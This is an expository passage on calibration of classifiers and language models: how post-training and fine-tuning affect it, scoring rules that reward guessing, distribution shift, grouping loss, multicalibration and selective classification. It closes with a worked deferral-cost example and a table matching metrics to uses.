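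OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the ECE of the model's answer probabilities was 0.7% after pretraining and 7.4% after post-training. The comparison covers only one model, one multiple-choice test and one way of reading confidence, though many people took it as evidence that training on human preferences destroys calibration. The 7.4% error is also much smaller than the stated-confidence errors on Humanity's Last Exam, but the two tests differ in difficulty and method, so comparing them can't show how much post-training contributes to calibration error.

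Fine-tuning on a narrow task can have a similar effect. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. ECE fell to its lowest point early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. They found the same pattern in image classifiers, which fits Guo and colleagues' 2017 explanation of overconfidence.

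Their remedy is to keep a copy of the early model and use it as a reference:

1. Train until the stage at which calibration on validation data is good, and save the model.
2. Train from the start again with a penalty for moving the predicted probabilities away from those of the saved model.
3. Add another penalty, based on how close each example lies to the centre of its class in the saved model's internal features. Examples far from every centre get less confident targets.

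Xie and colleagues tested this on three language models with about 8 billion parameters and report that it improved calibration more than existing methods did. The approach relies on the early model correctly identifying which examples are uncertain. It applies to answer probabilities over a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly address the percentages that a chatbot writes.

Reinforcement learning can train those percentages. It usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. With $y=1$ for a correct answer, $y=0$ for a wrong one and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is $y-(q-y)^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

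$$p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty would not always reward that choice. With $p=q=0.5$, the expected reward would be $0.5+\ln 0.5\approx-0.19$, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

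Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, and that the added penalty improved it without lowering accuracy. Calibration also improved on datasets not used for training, which is encouraging for use under distribution shift. This result doesn't guarantee calibration on much harder questions, since the reward only covers the training questions.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

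Benchmark scoring gives developers little reason to fix overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points more on average than "I don't know". SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, scores answers this way, counting both a wrong patch and an expression of uncertainty as failures.

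The paper proposes that the instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has an expected value of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. This rewards a model for knowing on which side of the threshold its confidence lies. It doesn't check the exact percentage, so 0.80 and 0.99 lead to the same action.

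Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error next to accuracy, but Scale ranks the models by accuracy. The prompt requires an answer, so a model can express doubt only by stating low confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues against using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, the confident invention of false statements. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 0 if it invents them all and 100% if they are all right. Both cases are extreme, but they matter for users who read only the answer.

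### What counts as distribution shift

Researchers can say that a test involves distribution shift only if they know the training distribution. This was simple for models fine-tuned on a single dataset. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on standard text-classification tasks and found poorer calibration on data from other sources. They note that "out-of-domain" in language research has often meant a similar task from a different dataset. Similarly, the MMLU paper describes UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, as tested "under distribution shift", but it doesn't apply the label to GPT-3, which had no such fine-tuning.

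A test question can be unfamiliar in format but familiar in content to a model pretrained on much of the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that MMLU's format differs from the text in which models acquire their knowledge. But GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia and other text related to the questions, and may have included some of the questions. They checked for this by measuring how predictable each subject's questions were to the model, since memorised text should be easy to predict. Accuracy was not higher on subjects with more predictable questions (the correlation was −0.43 without examples in the prompt), which suggests that memorisation wasn't widespread. However, a comparison of subject averages can't rule out a few memorised questions.

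When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training data, outsiders can't be sure whether the model was trained on a test's questions. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that a web search could easily answer and has a private set for detecting overfitting. But its public questions have been online since January 2025, and later models may have trained on them or on discussions of them. A fall in calibration error from one year to the next could therefore be partly due to models' familiarity with the questions.

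Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still study shifts they can identify without it, such as a shift to a language with little text online. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) tested models in languages in which the models had seen no training examples for the task. Calibration was clearly worse in languages with little available text and in those whose structure differs greatly from English. Temperature scaling and label smoothing improved calibration, and a few labelled examples in the language often reduced the error substantially. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) extends this work to instruction-tuned models and includes the RMS error among its measures.

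Researchers can also describe a change in difficulty without the training data. From GSM8k to the harder Humanity's Last Exam, o1's accuracy fell by 88 percentage points and its average confidence by only 7. For o3, accuracy fell by 76 points and confidence by 29, a larger adjustment but still far too small. On a test made of 73% GSM8k questions and 27% Humanity's Last Exam questions, o3's average confidence and accuracy would both be about 76%, even though it would still be underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

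## 2021 to 2026: the case for and against calibration under shift as a measure of reliability

### Knowing when to override a model

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues treat calibration as part of monitoring, together with detecting anomalies and finding hidden behaviour. They argue that people overseeing a deployed system must decide when to trust it and when to override it, and that those who can't tell may defer too often and give up too much control. Calibrated probabilities could help them judge where the model's competence ends.

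A calibrated probability lets an overseer compare the model's chance of being right with that of an alternative, such as a human expert. Suppose a radiologist reads 85% of difficult scans correctly, and the model gives its reading of one such scan a confidence of 0.7. If the model is calibrated on difficult scans, the radiologist should probably go with their own judgement. They couldn't make this comparison if they knew only that the model was less sure about this scan than about most others.

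The argument applies most strongly to unfamiliar inputs. A model's past record shows roughly how far to trust it on familiar data, but there is no such record for unfamiliar data, where the model is also more likely to be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call calibration on data unlike the training data "the greater challenge". They also suggest that future systems output conditional probabilities, such as 60% if some other event occurs and 25% if it doesn't. An overseer who had more information than the model about that other event could then adjust the probability.

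### Comparing calibration error with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If a safety score rises whenever models get larger, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. Hendrycks is a co-author. Their method for language models was:

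1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most between models (the first principal component). This is the capability score, and it accounted for 71% of the variation.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with safety scores oriented so that higher is better.

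They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For calibration, they used accuracy on the same dataset in place of the capability score:

| Models and data | Correlation of accuracy with RMS calibration | Correlation of accuracy with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| Base models (no chat training), MMLU | 2.5% | 98.6% |
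| Image models, ImageNet | 15.2% | 98.5% |

Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error because they conclude that it measures something distinct from capability, while the Brier score is mostly a proxy for accuracy when comparing different models. They also found that RMS error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so it can reveal a harmful side effect of training that accuracy would miss.

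The correlations are less precise than they look. With 26 chat models, the 95% confidence interval around the 20.1% correlation runs from roughly −20% to 55%, so the true value might not be low by the paper's own standard.

The low correlation may also not hold under shift, because these tests used ordinary MMLU questions and ImageNet images. A model's average overconfidence can't exceed its error rate, so accuracy has more influence on calibration error when mistakes are common. In the AugMix comparison of seven training methods, the rank correlation between high accuracy and low RMS calibration error was 0.56 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.82 on corrupted ones. On ImageNet-A, Orhan's five networks ranked in the same order on both measures. These samples are small, but they suggest that RMS error is most distinct from capability on familiar data, where it matters least to the oversight argument.

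### The reply from scoring theory

Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with capability doesn't necessarily show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

RMS calibration error has been described as essentially the Brier score without refinement. But refinement depends on more than accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 has a refinement of 0.16, while a model with the same accuracy that reports 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong has a refinement of 0. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero, so the metric can give a perfect score to an uninformative model, such as one that always predicts the base rate.

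The choice of Brier score probably contributed to the high correlations too. Ren and colleagues used the version that covers every class, but their explanation decomposes the version that covers only the top answer. The two can move in opposite directions. On four-option questions, a calibrated model that always gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.188 in both versions (averaged over the options in the first). A calibrated model that always gives its top answer 60% and splits the rest evenly does better on the all-class version (0.147) but worse on the top-answer version (0.24). The top-answer version might therefore follow accuracy less closely.

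One way to keep refinement while removing much of the effect of accuracy is to compare the top-answer Brier score $B$ with that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy $a$:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B}{a(1-a)}$$

The model that always reports 0.8 gets a skill of 0, and the one that perfectly separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones gets 1. Skill is negative when miscalibration lowers the score more than separating the answers raises it.

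### Groups that an average hides

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, but an overseer decides about one case at a time. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that assigns some people a 0.6 probability of having cancer. It is calibrated, since 60% of them have cancer, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another.

They measure this problem with the grouping loss, which is the part of a proper score that comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability $Q$ among cases with the same confidence $S$:

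$$\text{grouping loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S])^2\big]$$

In the cancer example, the two subgroups must be the same size, so the grouping loss is $0.4^2=0.16$. The Brier score is 0.24, and the remaining 0.08 is irreducible because nobody can predict which members of the 20% subgroup have cancer. Refinement is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss, so an ordinary calibration analysis can't show how much of the refinement term a better model could remove.

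The true probabilities are unknown, but one can estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues grouped answers with similar confidence and used a decision tree to split each group by the network's internal features. They built the tree on half of the data, compared accuracy between its branches on the other half, and corrected for sampling noise and the width of the confidence bins.

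In tests of 15 image models trained on ImageNet, most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R's drawings, toys and other renditions, and the results on corrupted images were similar. The models had little or none on ordinary ImageNet images. Recalibration didn't help. One recalibrated ConvNeXt was calibrated overall on ImageNet-R but strongly overconfident on one group of images and underconfident on the other. The groups seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it was. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics it hadn't trained on but not on the five it had.

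This is a serious objection to using calibration under shift to summarize reliability, because the hidden differences appeared mainly on shifted data. These differences also make overall calibration depend on the mix of images, as with the sharp and dim photographs described earlier.

Multicalibration, a stricter requirement, addresses this. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where groups can overlap. A common training method repeatedly finds the group with the worst calibration and corrects the model for that group. The paper reports that this causes essentially no loss of accuracy. Multicalibration generalises the approach of Wald and colleagues, whose groups were hospitals or regions.

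Choosing the groups is difficult. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only groups that someone specified in advance or that the search flagged, and that the number of combined groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The known limit on the number of corrections also grows with $1/\alpha^3$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed calibration error, so halving $\alpha$ multiplies the limit by eight. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) states that full multicalibration is infeasible in practice with more than a few classes. For unfamiliar inputs, a developer would have to anticipate the relevant groups and have labelled examples of them.

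A simpler check is to train a second model to predict whether the first one is right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, draw on a proof that a model is strongly multicalibrated if and only if it accurately predicts its own errors. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's confidence does, that confidence is miscalibrated for some group of inputs. The check still needs labelled data like the data the model will be used on.

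### Which shifts, and whose labels

A calibration score under shift also depends on which shifts the tester chose. Mixup, for example, did well on corrupted photographs and very badly on drawings. Accuracy under shift has the same limitation, and researchers still measure it. This limitation is a reason to report each kind of shift separately, because the choice of test set would influence how models rank on a single average.

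Single labels can also be a problem, because they hide real ambiguity in inputs that people label differently. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then compared how well each matched that spread. The difference in Brier score was only 0.002 to 0.003 for CIFAR-10 images, which had about 51 annotations each, but averaged 0.079 for pairs of sentences whose logical relation 100 people had judged.

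The language result probably exaggerates the effect of the labels. The sentence pairs came from a collection known for its ambiguity, and the second temperature was fitted on that collection, which gave it an advantage. In five of the six language tests, the second temperature also lowered ECE measured against single labels, in one case from 24.1% to 4.1%. Much of the difference may therefore come from the shift to harder examples. The image results are a cleaner comparison and suggest that label disagreement matters little for ordinary object recognition.

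### When ranking is enough

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this requires good ranking but not calibration. One can choose the threshold on validation data, for example to reject 20% of cases or to keep errors among accepted answers below 5%, without interpreting the confidence values as probabilities.

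Calibration error does not always reflect how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round a very high softmax confidence to exactly 1, which barely changes the calibration error but erases the order of those answers. They measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 85.9% at the standard 32-bit precision and 94.9% at 64-bit.

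Improving calibration often doesn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot compared selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE for three networks but left the distance from the ideal almost unchanged. Ensembles reduced that distance the most, because averaging several networks can reorder the answers.

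Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of images ranked by confidence when there are more than two classes. An image with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and one with scores of 1, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.73. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.58 and 0.62, so the second image ranks higher.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for spotting wrong answers, because they often reduced the confidence gap between right and wrong ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm on ImageNet, but *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that suitable calibration techniques can help with certain tasks. Together, these findings suggest that a lower calibration error does not necessarily make mistakes easier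 to find.

Tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, show a similar split. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Their ability to rank successes above failures had generally improved on 26 customer-service tasks, but not on 165 general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Someone looking only at calibration error would have concluded that users could now spot failures more easily on both sets of tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also includes both calibration and ranking in its definition of predictability.

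However, distribution shift weakens the case for ranking alone. Jaeger and colleagues set a confidence threshold on ordinary CIFAR-100 images to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 15%. It worked on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones, because the corruption had changed the link between confidence and accuracy. Calibration fails for the same reason. A rule that rejects the least confident 20% of answers is safer in this respect, because one can reset its threshold with unlabelled data, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the other 80%.

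### A deferral example

Suppose a system classifies 1,000 unfamiliar cases. An uncaught mistake carries a loss of 10 units, and asking a person, who we assume is always right, carries a loss of 2. Someone who trusts the system's stated confidence $c$ expects a loss of $10(1-c)$ from accepting an answer, so they should accept answers with confidence above 0.8 and refer the rest to a person.

Models A and B are both right in 750 cases:

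| Model | Cases | Confidence | Accuracy | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.84 | 0.82 | Accept, 90 mistakes | 900 |
| A | 500 | 0.70 | 0.68 | Defer | 1,000 |
| B | 600 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Accept, 30 mistakes | 300 |
| B | 400 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Defer | 800 |

Model A has an RMS calibration error of 2%, compared with 10% for model B, but A's total cost is 1,900, compared with 1,100 for B. B is overconfident, but it separates easy cases from hard ones much better, and its confidence errors are too small to change the right decision.

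Now consider model C, which is the same as B except that it gives the 400 harder cases a confidence of 0.85. The rule then accepts everything, including 250 mistakes:

| Model | RMS error | AUROC | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.183 | 1,900 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.137 | 1,100 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.192 | 2,500 |

RMS error wrongly ranks A above B, and AUROC doesn't distinguish B from C. With some labelled cases, the operator could raise the threshold for C to 0.9 and reduce its cost to 1,100, so ranking is enough if the operator can reset the threshold. Without labels, C's overconfidence gives it the highest cost of the three.

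The Brier score ranks the models correctly here, but it doesn't always. If asking a person cost only 0.2, the threshold would be 0.98. Model A would then defer every case, at a cost of 200. Model B is slightly overconfident near 1, so it would still accept its 600 most confident answers when it should defer them, for a total cost of 380. The costs determine which errors in confidence matter, and a general-purpose score doesn't include them.

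### Matching the metric to the use

The best measure therefore depends on what someone does with the confidence:

| Use | Suitable measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh a stated probability against other evidence | Calibration error, with accuracy and average confidence | Doesn't show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Send a fixed share of cases to a person | Error rate among the remaining answers | Doesn't check the probabilities |
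| Accept answers above a fixed confidence | Error rate above that threshold on shifted data | Applies to one threshold |
| Compare recalibrations of one model | Brier score or negative log-likelihood | Doesn't separate calibration from refinement |
| Compare models of different accuracy | RMS error, accuracy and a ranking measure together | Gives no single order of models |
| Protect particular groups | Calibration error in each group | Misses groups that nobody listed |
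| Make decisions with known costs | Total cost of the decisions | Changes with the costs |

AUROC can be misleading when models differ in accuracy, because a model can raise it by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues prefer the average error rate among accepted answers, which also counts the mistakes a classifier could have avoided. Their example is ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate confidence. Its original paper reported better ranking than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and gave a lower average error rate among accepted answers (6.7% against 7.3%).

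How reliable a model's confidence must be also depends on whether anyone checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a person who reviews a coding assistant's work can catch its failures, while an unattended customer-service agent's mistakes take effect directly. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest might be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as an unattended customer-service agent.
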